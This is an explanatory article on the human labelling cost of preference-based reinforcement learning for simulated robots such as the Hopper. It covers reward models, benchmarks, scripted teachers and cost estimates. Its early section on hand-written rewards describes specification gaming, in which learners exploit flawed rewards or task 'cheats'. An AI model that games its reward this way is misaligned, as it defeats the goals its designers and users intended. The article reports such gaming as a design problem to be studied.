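# The cost of human labelling in preference-based reinforcement learning for simulated robots

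## What is a learned reward model, and where do people come into training it?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a simulated robot without a hand-written formula for good behaviour. People watch pairs of short video clips of the robot and say which clip is better. From their answers, a neural network called the reward model learns to score every moment of the robot's behaviour. The robot's controller then learns to maximise those scores over millions of simulated steps, far more than anyone could watch. The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, and chatbot developers later adopted it. Simulated steps are usually very cheap compared with human labour, so the cost of the method depends heavily on how many answers people must give and how long each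 answer takes.

### A one-legged robot in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, guided by a score. The usual example in this field is the Hopper, a two-dimensional robot in a physics simulator, with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot joined by three hinges. At every step the controller receives the robot's *state*, which in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation consists of 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles, and the speeds at which the body and its joints are moving. The controller then outputs an *action*, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at the hinges, and the simulator calculates where the robot will be 0.008 seconds later. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. In current work the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. One attempt is an *episode*,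 which for the Hopper lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. A recorded run is a *rollout*.

The policy's behaviour depends on the *reward*, a number it receives after each step. The standard Hopper reward is one point for being upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. A hopper that moves at 2 metres per second with all three motors at full strength gets 1 + 2 − 0.003 = 2.997 points in that step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the whole episode (many algorithms count later rewards for slightly less). A higher reward per step can still give a lower return, because the episode ends if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or leans by more than about 11 degrees. A hopper that moves at 3 metres per second and falls after 50 steps collects about 200 points, while one that moves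 at 1 metre per second for all 1,000 steps collects about 2,000.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

For forward motion the reward is easy to write, since speed is already a number in the simulator. A backflip is harder. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints the reward that its researchers wrote for one:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

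Physics does not determine those three weights. Writing the formula took two hours, and the robot learned to flip, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than a flip learned from human comparisons. This is a single anecdote from the developers of the competing method.

Better evidence comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a toy problem in which an agent on a small grid should be fed for as many steps as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose best possible policy was not the one they intended. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to experts grading each situation by how good it looked, whereas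 the algorithm adds those rewards up into a return. Rewarding the agent for having drunk looks harmless, for example, but if it earns as much when hungry and not thirsty as when fed, it gets the highest return by standing by the water and drinking forever. Designing a reward for a robot with many joints is unlikely to be easier.

DeepMind (2020) calls the general phenomenon specification gaming and attributes it to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which has only maximised the reward it was given. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), who designed the benchmark described in *DeepMind Control Suite*, report that it is surprisingly easy to write control tasks that a learner can solve by "cheats". They ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the tasks until the exploits were gone.

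A person who cannot write a reward function could in principle supply the reward by scoring each step as it happens, but this would take too long. A million steps is a modest amount of practice, equal to 2.2 hours of hopping. At one second per score, scoring them all would take 278 hours, or about seven working weeks. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and conclude that the amount of feedback has to fall by several orders of magnitude.

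### The training loop

People judge a small sample of the robot's behaviour, and a reward model trained on those judgements predicts how they would judge the rest.

1. The policy acts in the simulator and produces rollouts. At the start its weights are random, so the hopper mostly twitches and falls over.

2. A program cuts short *segments* (clips) out of the rollouts, one to two seconds long in the 2017 work, and shows a person two of them as video. This is a *query*. The person picks one clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". For the Hopper, the written instructions put movement to the right first and used the height of the robot's centre to break near-ties.

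3. An optimiser fits the reward model to all the answers so far. The reward model is a network that takes in the state and action of a single step and puts out a single number, the *predicted reward*.

4. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predicted rewards in the place where the simulator's own reward would otherwise go.

5. The improved policy produces new rollouts, and the loop goes back to the second step.

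Christiano and colleagues run these processes at the same time. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe the same basic loop as two alternating phases, one for the policy and one for the reward model.

The repetition is essential. After the first round, people have compared only different ways of falling over, so the reward model's score for a proper hop is an extrapolation. Step 4 pushes the policy towards any behaviour with a high predicted reward, even when that prediction is wrong. People correct these errors by comparing new examples of what the policy does.

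Researchers need to take care that the information really comes from people. An episode that stops when the hopper falls contains a hint that falling matters, so Christiano and colleagues removed that rule and made all episodes the same length. They also dropped the penalty on large torques from the benchmark reward, because viewers cannot see torque in a video and their comparisons could not be expected to reflect it.

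### How an answer changes the model

Step 3 needs a bridge between "the left clip is better" and a number for every step. Christiano and colleagues take it from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. The model's probability that a person prefers A is then

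P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Only the difference between the two sums matters. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. The reward model's weights are then adjusted to make the *cross-entropy loss*, added up over all the answers, as small as possible:

loss = −μ(A) × ln P(A preferred to B) − μ(B) × ln P(B preferred to A)

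Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the person chose A, and the other way round if the person chose B.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they choose B. The size of the loss gradient with respect to either sum is one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. An answer the model was already almost certain of therefore changes it very little, even though it takes the person just as long to give.

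A label doesn't show which moment made the clip better. The formula uses only the sum of the clip's predicted rewards, so a label pushes the prediction for every step in the clip equally. The network needs many comparisons, with good and bad moments in different combinations, to separate the steps that people like from those that happened to be in the same clip.

A tie sets μ(A) and μ(B) to one half each. In the example this gives a loss of 0.81. The loss is lowest (0.69) when the two sums are equal, so training on a tie draws the sums together. This makes a tie a *label*, meaning a usable answer to one query. If the person answers "can't tell", the program discards the answer, and the person has spent time on the query without producing a label. The number of queries in one study may therefore not be comparable with the number of labels in another.

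The plain formula implies that people almost never choose wrongly when one clip is much better than the other, but a person can press the wrong key on an easy pair too. With a gap of 10 between the sums, one such mistake would add 10 to the loss, about thirty times as much as the agreeing answer above. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random. This keeps the probability of any choice from falling below 5%, so the same mistake adds only 3. The formula also assumes that people value a good moment at the start of a clip exactly as much as one at the end, which is convenient but may not be true.

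### What the numbers mean

The predicted rewards have no natural unit. If the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step raises both sums by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the zero point. Doubling every predicted reward in the example would move the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, so the fit does settle on a scale, but that scale reflects how consistently people answered and is unrelated to metres per second. If their answers were perfectly consistent, the loss would keep falling as the predicted rewards grew, and the fit would never settle on a scale.

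In practice researchers pick a scale that suits the learning algorithm, which they can do because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy. Christiano and colleagues rescale the output to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Lee and colleagues pass it through a bounded function, and found that the learned reward still followed the benchmark's own reward reasonably well, on a different scale. The zero point can cause harm if episodes end at a fall. The hopper then maximises its total predicted reward by staying up if all the predicted rewards are positive, and by falling as soon as possible if they are all negative, whatever people said about the clips. Fixed-length episodes remove this problem too.

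Labels and predicted rewards are different quantities, though the literature does not always distinguish them. A label is a person's answer about two clips. A predicted reward is a network's output for one step, and no person looks at that step. DeepMind (2017) described this as training the agent from a "reward predictor" instead of the rewards it collects from its environment. Some later algorithms store old experience and recompute its predicted rewards whenever the reward model changes. This is called relabelling, but it takes no human time. A training run may use a thousand labels and several million predicted rewards, but only the labels count towards the *label budget*, the number of labels the run is allowed to use.

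### The benchmark suites

Researchers mostly test learned rewards on tasks that already have a hand-written reward. They hide this *true reward* from the learner and use it afterwards to measure the policy. Lee and colleagues divide the return of a policy trained on the learned reward by the return of a policy trained on the true reward. This *normalised return* is 1 when the two policies do equally well. The true reward also lets a program, called a scripted teacher, answer the queries in place of a person.

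Most of the tasks come from a few collections, all built on MuJoCo, a free physics engine. OpenAI Gym, which the Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium, includes the Hopper and similar robots, and *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still used three of them. The DeepMind Control Suite has a similar range of bodies. Its rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and its episodes last 1,000 steps, so a return cannot exceed 1,000. Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer, and performance is measured by how often the arm succeeds.

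Results often do not carry over between these collections, even when the tasks share a name. The Control Suite's Hopper has an extra joint compared with the Gym version, and its episodes do not end early after a fall. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, ran the same algorithms on both versions, and two that did well on the Gym Hopper earned no reward on the other. Meta-World's rewards have also changed between versions. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that the maintainers had replaced the original rewards, which reached about 1,200 per step on one task, with a set that stops at 10, and that published comparisons had mixed the two. A label count from one suite, or from one version of it, is therefore weak evidence about how many labels another would need.

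## How much human time did the 2017 experiments need?

Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. The simulated robot tasks took about an hour or less each, and the Atari video games, tested with the same method, took several hours. They concluded that labelling had become about as cheap as computing, and that using fewer labels would save little more. Many later researchers disagree, mostly because they count different costs.

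### Earlier work with fewer queries

Researchers had trained controllers from comparisons before 2017, with far fewer queries. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used pairs of short runs that started from the same state. About 25 queries were enough to teach a two-link robot to swing up into a handstand. Teaching an underpowered car to escape from a valley took between 50 and more than 500, depending on the method used to choose them. A program, rather than a person, answered the queries by comparing each run with a good policy the researchers had designed by hand.

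*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) asked about whole trajectories instead. After each new attempt, the expert said whether it was better than the best attempt so far. About 15 answers were enough for the car task, where one attempt could last 1,000 steps. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) needed two answers on average to balance a pole on a cart and 15 to keep a bicycle upright. Here too, programs stood in for the user in most of the experiments.

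These counts are low partly because the earlier systems had little to learn. Wilson and colleagues' cart-and-pole controller had 12 adjustable weights, and the 2014 system described each attempt at a similar task with nine numbers that its designers had chosen. Christiano and colleagues say that this earlier work relied on hand-coded features. That description doesn't quite fit *APRIL*, in which a clustering program derived the features from the robot's own sensor readings. Still, the 2017 reward model started from the raw state and action, and it had about 5,000 weights to fit for the Hopper.

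Christiano and colleagues say that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because they showed people short clips instead of whole trajectories. This can only be a rough estimate, since programs gave most of the answers in the earlier experiments and nobody timed a person. But it is plausible that short clips take less time per comparison, since Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2014 that long demonstrations make ranking mistakes more likely.

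### The 2017 experiments

The eight robotics tasks came from OpenAI Gym: a hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant", a reaching arm and two pole-balancing tasks. For each, Christiano and colleagues trained policies on the true reward, on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, and on 700 queries to a person. Every clip lasted 1.5 seconds.

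The labelling was spread over the training run. A quarter of the 700 comparisons (175) showed the random movements of an untrained policy. The rest came in at a falling rate, which was supposed to halve after two million simulation steps. Someone therefore had to be available while the policy trained, even though the total work was small.

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm answered most of the queries, taking 3 to 5 seconds each on average. At that speed, 700 queries take 35 to 58 minutes. The seven Atari games used 5,500 queries each, so the upper figure of five hours implies about 3.3 seconds per query. The paper's introduction gives a minimum of 15 minutes instead of 30, but 30 is more believable for the robots, because 700 answers in 15 minutes would allow 1.3 seconds for each, less than the length of a clip.

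Christiano and colleagues report that policies trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward on all eight robotics tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it gives credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. On Atari, the method did worse than training on the true reward in several games but still learned a good deal in most of them.

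The team also taught three behaviours for which the benchmarks have no reward. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries in less than an hour. Labelling took about half as long as the two hours OpenAI spent writing a backflip reward by hand. The half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, also in under an hour. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the policy learned from roughly 1,300 queries to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them. Because none of the three behaviours has a true reward to score against, the evidence for them is a set of videos.

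People gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's experience according to one version of the abstract, and on about 0.1% according to the version that Christiano and colleagues published in the conference proceedings. The backflip allows a check. According to OpenAI, the policy trained for about 70 hours of simulated time. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of video, which is 1.1% of 70 hours. The 0.1% figure does not fit this example, although it agrees with the paper's conclusion that the method cuts human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude.

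### People compared with a scripted teacher

The study used human and scripted labels on the same tasks, so the two can be compared. On the robotics tasks other than the ant, Christiano and colleagues found human feedback to be between half as efficient as scripted feedback and equally efficient. At the low end of that range, 700 human labels are as useful as 350 scripted ones. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often performed about as well as 3,300 scripted ones, which is 40% fewer.

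The researchers suggest three reasons for the Atari results, which could also apply to the robots. People make mistakes, and contractors working on the same run may judge by different standards. Contractors also work at irregular times, whereas a scripted teacher answers at once. If nobody labels for two hours, the policy keeps training with an outdated reward model, and when the contractor returns and answers a large batch, many of the clips show the same stage of learning. The Hopper's progress with human labels was irregular, which the researchers attribute to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

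On the ant task, human labels clearly worked better than scripted ones. The contractors' instructions put standing upright ahead of speed, and standing upright turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The advantage may have come from the written criterion rather than human judgement, in which case a scripted teacher that followed the same rule might have done just as well.

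These comparisons are all weak evidence. Each human result is a single training run, while the scripted results are averages over five runs on the robots and three on Atari. Training on learned rewards varies a lot from run to run, so a twofold difference on one task could be luck. The researchers also labelled the reaching arm and the half-cheetah themselves for lack of time, as well as all the new behaviours. That leaves six robotics runs with labels from outsiders. The people who labelled the backflip in under an hour had built the system and knew what a useful answer looked like.

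### A formula for the cost

The human cost of a training run depends on four numbers:

human time = usable labels ÷ share of queries answered × seconds per query

cost = human time × hourly wage

Suppose a run needs 700 labels, and people take 4 seconds per query and answer "can't tell" 20% of the time. They must answer 700 ÷ 0.8 = 875 queries, which takes 3,500 seconds, or about 58 minutes. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, their time costs about $7.

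The 20% is an assumption, and the real share depends on the task. Contractors on one pole-balancing task were told to expect many "can't tell" answers because the pole was often off the screen. The 2017 results also suggest that people might have to give up to twice as many labels as a scripted teacher, so if the number of labels comes from an experiment with a scripted teacher, the total in the example could rise to just under two hours. The formula also leaves out paid time in which nobody is answering, such as reading the instructions or waiting for the policy to produce new clips.

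More recent prices for this exact work are hard to find. In *PAWS* (2026), ten non-authors compared clips of a simulated robot arm, 500 pairs for each of two tasks, but its description of the labelling gives neither a time nor a wage. Wages for other kinds of video annotation allow a rough estimate. Annotators in *PlaylistEval* (2026), who chose between two answers to questions about long videos, earned an average of $8.23 an hour. US annotators in *EgoNormia* (2025), who watched a clip and chose the most fitting of several written options, earned $18.95 an hour. At those wages, the 58-minute example would cost about $8 or $18.

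There are also recent figures for robot video, but for slower kinds of work:

- In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked when events began and ended, to a tenth of a second, and described each one. The median clip took 5 minutes per pass, and a pass took roughly 24 times the length of the video.
- In *ARM* (2026), annotators got through 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes, when they only had to sort them into three classes. When they had to mark the boundaries between subtasks, they managed 100.
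- For *RoboAtom* (2026), naming a robot's actions and correcting their start and end points cost about $100 per hour of video, even with AI models preparing drafts.

A 2017-style comparison of two clips totalling 3 seconds takes about 4 seconds. Per second of video, this is nearly 20 times as fast as the event marking in *RoboGaze*, so annotation prices from projects like *RoboGaze* are a poor guide to the price of a preference label.

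### Was labelling already cheap enough in 2017?

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they were "already hitting diminishing returns" from reducing the number of labels. Their supporting calculation, in a footnote, covers one Atari run. A cloud machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. Collecting 5,000 labels took about five hours, which comes to $36 at the minimum wage.

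The total is $61. Halving the number of labels would save $18, or 30%, and eliminating them would save 59%. If a person had to score every step, labour would be nearly the whole cost, and a tenfold reduction in feedback would cut the total almost tenfold. Further reductions in labelling therefore bring diminishing returns, as long as the prices of computing and labour stay in about the same proportion. If computing became much cheaper and wages did not, labels would make up a larger share of the cost.

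Later papers describe the same work very differently. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that labelling many queries takes "tremendous human effort", which limits practical use. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, cite the 5,500 labels per Atari policy as a large amount of human labelling, although the 2017 paper priced almost the same amount at $36. They add that most robotics research on preferences takes its answers from a reward function instead of from people, "due to cost constraints".

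Both descriptions can be right, because the footnote gives the human time for one run of an algorithm that already works. A researcher who wants to publish a new algorithm has to compare several methods on several tasks, and repeat each run to average out luck. The table shows the 58-minute example multiplied to account for these extra runs.

| What people label | Labels | Hours | Cost at $7.25 an hour | Cost at $18.95 an hour |
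|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 700 | 1 | $7 | $18 |
| Five runs | 3,500 | 5 | $35 | $92 |
| Five runs on each of eight tasks | 28,000 | 39 | $282 | $737 |
| The same for four methods | 112,000 | 156 | $1,128 | $2,948 |

The last row represents about four weeks of full-time work for one person. Many laboratories could spare that much time, but it is a lot of work compared with using a scripted teacher, which gives the same 112,000 answers almost immediately and for free.

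Tuning the algorithm requires more labels. To find out which parts of it mattered, such as the way it picks queries and the length of the clips, Christiano and colleagues tested six altered versions on the simulated robots, with five runs of each and 700 labels per run. That is 21,000 labels for every task, which would take a person about 23 hours at 4 seconds each. The team used scripted labels for all these tests. This supports the later authors on this point, since human labels took little enough time for a demonstration but the team did not use them to develop the method.

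Recent experiments with people are correspondingly small. In one experiment in *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers did the labelling themselves, giving 100 labels per run with three runs per method. At 4 seconds per answer, that is 20 minutes for each method. Sharing labels also saves time. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reused sets of 100 to 500 labelled pairs from two earlier projects, and for *Uni-RLHF* (2024) about 100 paid crowd workers labelled robot recordings and other data that anyone can now use. Sharing works when the policy learns from a fixed collection of recordings, but in the 2017 training loop each policy produces new behaviour that the old labels do not cover. A new task needs new labels in either case.

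The footnote's use of the minimum wage is also a weakness. That wage may be realistic for judging which hopper moves further to the right, but the domain experts who labelled the pairs reused in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* would presumably cost more. At an assumed engineer's rate of $100 an hour, the 58-minute example costs $97 instead of $7, which is still little for a company that needs one working policy.

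Labelling can take much more time when the videos are longer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to fold a pair of shorts, among other tasks. In their method, people compare two recordings on up to ten separate points, such as speed and the quality of each fold. To compare this fairly with the usual single question, they wanted around 2,400 labels from each method. They stopped at 1,336 for the single question because the full number "would have been prohibitively costly". At the speed of the 2017 contractors, the missing thousand or so labels would have taken about 70 minutes. But these annotators were watching complete attempts to fold the shorts three times, and the single question gave only one label per pair of videos.

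## Do results from simulated teachers hold for human labellers?

Results from simulated teachers partly hold for human labellers. Most published label counts come from scripted teachers. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared such a teacher with people on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on the scripted teacher's labels during labelling, but fell behind afterwards. Some evidence also suggests that people, unlike scripted teachers, do not judge clips by adding up rewards. Different people may also want different things.

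### Why researchers use scripted teachers

At 4 seconds per label, a person would need 15.6 hours to provide 1,400 labels for each of ten runs, and that covers only one setting of one method on one task. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 queries per run for walking robots and up to 20,000 for robot-arm tasks. At the same speed, 20,000 queries would take 22 hours, and ten such runs would take nearly six working weeks. Lee and colleagues call this prohibitive, and Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues attribute the field's reliance on synthetic feedback to the cost and complexity of user studies.

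Scripted teachers also make results easier to interpret. If a policy scores badly after training on scripted labels, the algorithm has failed to recover a reward that the researchers know exactly. With human labels, a bad score may instead mean that the people wanted something other than the benchmark's reward.

### The B-Pref teacher

The simplest scripted teacher adds up the true rewards in each clip and picks the clip with the larger sum. Lee and colleagues call this perfect teacher the Oracle, and built an adjustable version that can also make human-like errors. For each query, the program goes through four steps:

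1. *Skip.* If neither clip's sum reaches the skip threshold, the teacher gives no label. A person might do the same after watching two robots lie on the floor.

2. *Tie.* If the two sums differ by less than the tie threshold, the teacher declares a tie.

3. *Choice.* Otherwise the teacher picks a clip at random, with a higher probability for the better one.

4. *Mistake.* With a fixed probability, the program reverses the choice.

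The probability in step 3 comes from the same formula that the reward model uses, but with true rewards in place of predicted ones and with two extra settings:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × S(A)) / (exp(β × S(A)) + exp(β × S(B)))

S(A) = sum over the clip's steps of γ^(steps left in the clip) × true reward

The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At zero the teacher picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity its error rate falls towards zero. With β = 1, the teacher is wrong 27% of the time if the clips' total rewards differ by one point and 0.7% of the time if they differ by five. The error rate therefore depends on the units of the reward. If all of a benchmark's rewards were multiplied by ten, a teacher that had been wrong 27% of the time would almost never be wrong. The same β can therefore simulate labellers of very different reliability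 on different tasks, or on two versions of a Meta-World task.

The discount γ imitates a short-sighted labeller, one who remembers the end of a clip better than the beginning. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight and the first step carries 0.06%.

Fixed thresholds for skips and ties would have the same problem with units, so Lee and colleagues set both to a tenth of the average total reward of a clip from the current policy. Both thresholds therefore rise as the policy improves. If the policy gets a total reward of 400 in a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step clip has a total reward of 20 and each threshold is 2.

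The benchmark compares the Oracle with five teachers that each have one flaw: β = 1, γ = 0.9, a 10% chance of a mistake, skips or ties. This isolates the effect of each flaw, but a real person presumably has all of them at once. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single teacher may not match real behaviour and suggest combining the teachers.

### Which flaws do harm?

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on a two-legged walker, the four-legged Quadruped and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is the 2017 method with a newer algorithm for training the policy. PEBBLE has the robot explore before the first query and relabels stored experience. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially those with the arm.

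Both algorithms learned fairly well from the Oracle and from the teachers that skip or declare ties. On Quadruped, they learned better from the teachers that skip or declare ties than from the Oracle's perfect labels. A likely reason ties helped is that they avoid a forced choice between nearly equal clips. If one clip earns 10.00 points and the other 10.01, the Oracle has to label the second one better, and training pushes their predicted rewards apart as though the difference mattered. A tie draws the predicted rewards together, which is closer to the truth. An interface that forces people to choose may therefore produce worse labels than one with a button for ties.

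Wrong labels were much more harmful. Both algorithms often did poorly with the teacher that reverses one answer in ten and with the β = 1 teacher. The β = 1 teacher may be especially unhelpful early in training. If clips from an untrained policy earn only a point or two, the two clips in most pairs differ by less than a point, and the teacher's answers are not much better than chance.

Lee and colleagues also tried a standard remedy, label smoothing, which trains the reward model to be 95% sure of each answer instead of 100%. It is closely related to the allowance for random answers in the 2017 work. Label smoothing made little difference on the walker with 500 queries and a 10% mistake rate.

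### How much information does a wrong answer cost?

Information theory gives a rough price for mistakes. If either answer is equally likely beforehand, a reliable choice between two clips carries one bit of information. If a fraction p of the answers are wrong, and nobody knows which ones, each answer carries at most

1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p) bits

For p = 0.1 this is 1 − 0.33 − 0.14 = 0.53 bits. About 1.9 such answers would supply as much information as one reliable answer. The table applies the formula to a run that would need 700 labels if they were all correct, with each label taking 4 seconds.

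| Wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | Labels needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 700 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 980 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1,320 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 2,520 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 5,900 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 24,100 | 26.8 |

Labelling cost rises steeply with the error rate, so it may be worth paying for slower, more careful answers when that rate is high. Asking several people about the same pair seems less efficient. If three people each have a 10% error rate, their majority answer is wrong 2.8% of the time and gives at most 0.82 bits of information. One answer on each of three separate pairs would give up to 1.59 bits for the same work.

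These multipliers are only a rough guide. The formula describes the best possible use of the answers, and a neural network trained with the usual loss falls short of that, partly because a wrong label on an easy pair adds so much to the loss. The training loop can also make early mistakes worse, since a bad reward model produces a bad policy, and people can teach the reward model little by labelling that policy's clips.

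There are also reasons to expect a lower cost. People probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label does less damage, while the B-Pref teacher reverses its answers equally often on easy and difficult pairs. Many queries also provide less than one bit of information even without mistakes, because the reward model can already predict the answer.

The formula fails altogether if the mistakes are systematic. If every labeller overlooks the same fault in the robot's gait, ten times as many labels will only reinforce the reward model's failure to penalise it.

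In the 2017 robot experiments, human labels were generally 50% to 100% as useful as scripted ones. If mistakes were the only cause of the difference, this formula would put the human error rate between zero and 11%.

### People and scripts on the same tasks

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple trained the Control Suite's walker to stand, walk and run. Each policy learned from 1,000 labels in ten rounds of 100, with the last round at step 190,000 of 500,000. The perfect teacher gave the scripted labels. For the human labels, 50 people compared each pair, and the majority answer became the label. In total, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers, which would take 311 hours at 4 seconds each.

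The table shows normalised return during and after labelling. Metcalf and colleagues average it over a stretch of training, so a policy that learns slowly scores low even if it performs well by the end.

| Period and source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 190,000, human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to step 190,000, scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After step 190,000, human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
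| After step 190,000, scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

During labelling, policies scored almost the same whether the labels came from humans or a scripted teacher. After labelling ended, the policies trained on human labels scored 36% lower on standing and 12% lower on walking and running. The number of labels needed from a perfect scripted teacher may therefore roughly match the number of human labels needed for a mediocre policy, but underestimate the number needed for a good one. The experiment does not show whether more human labels would have closed the gap.

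Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target, but the 50 labellers in their study agreed more with one another just before their policies fell behind. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

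One explanation is that the human labellers agreed on something other than the benchmark's reward. The scripted teacher answered from the same formula the researchers later used to score the policies, while the people had only a written description and a video. If they were satisfied with any reasonable way of standing, the policies trained on their labels would score lower. But people did not always get the behaviour they had asked for either. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the walking policy trained on human labels runs, with both feet off the ground at once.

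The first round gives a cleaner comparison, because people and the script labelled the same 200 pairs, except for 27 that the crowd could not label. They agreed on 71% of the pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The crowd often labelled pairs as ties, but the script never did, so every tie counted as a disagreement. The disagreement rate, which reached 42% for running, is therefore not the rate at which people were wrong.

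After this round and another 20,000 training steps, human labels led to higher scores than scripted ones on all three tasks: 0.66 to 0.54 on standing, 0.87 to 0.69 on walking and 1.01 to 0.96 on running. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties helped, which fits the Quadruped results. A scripted teacher with a tie threshold would have been a fairer comparison. The score of 1.01 doesn't mean that the robot could run, since the policy trained on the true reward was at the same early stage.

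Metcalf and colleagues found that discarding the pairs on which people disagreed in the first round of labelling did not reliably help. The 100 pairs with the most agreement gave a score of 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs. Standing also got worse, and running improved only from 1.01 to 1.08, which is within the variation between runs. The pairs with the least agreement gave the worst scores on every task. Pairs that everyone agrees on may be too obvious to teach the reward model much, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

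Metcalf and colleagues say that their results justify using scripted teachers to develop and compare algorithms. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested only one algorithm and would have needed at least two to show that a scripted teacher ranks algorithms in the same order as people would. Their human labels were also unusually clean, because each was the majority view of 50 people, while a typical project gets one answer per pair from one person.

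Some evidence suggests that the choice of algorithm matters more with human labels. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports using real human preferences to solve a variety of control tasks on which earlier methods fail. Its reward model can account for earlier events in a clip and give some moments more weight than others, whereas the standard formula weights every step equally. A simulated teacher that adds up rewards fits the standard formula exactly, so experiments with such a teacher would tend to hide this advantage.

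### Do people add up rewards?

All the B-Pref teachers judge a clip by the rewards collected during it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people also consider where the clip starts and ends. One of its examples compares a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall with a clip of a car that escapes a crash by scraping along the wall. The first clip ends before any collision, so it has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

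Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how much worse the behaviour is than the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. If actions have predictable results, the definition is

regret = best possible return from the clip's first state − (rewards during the clip + best possible return from its last state)

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In clip A it starts five steps away and moves two steps closer. In clip B it starts at the same place and moves two steps further away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the standard formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The same kind of formula, applied to the difference in regret, gives A a 98% chance.

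To test this, Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world, a simple simulation in which an agent moves from square to square. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to policies better aligned with the intended task. They also proved that unlimited labels generated by regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the original. Labels generated by summed reward are not always enough, for example when the teacher never makes a mistake.

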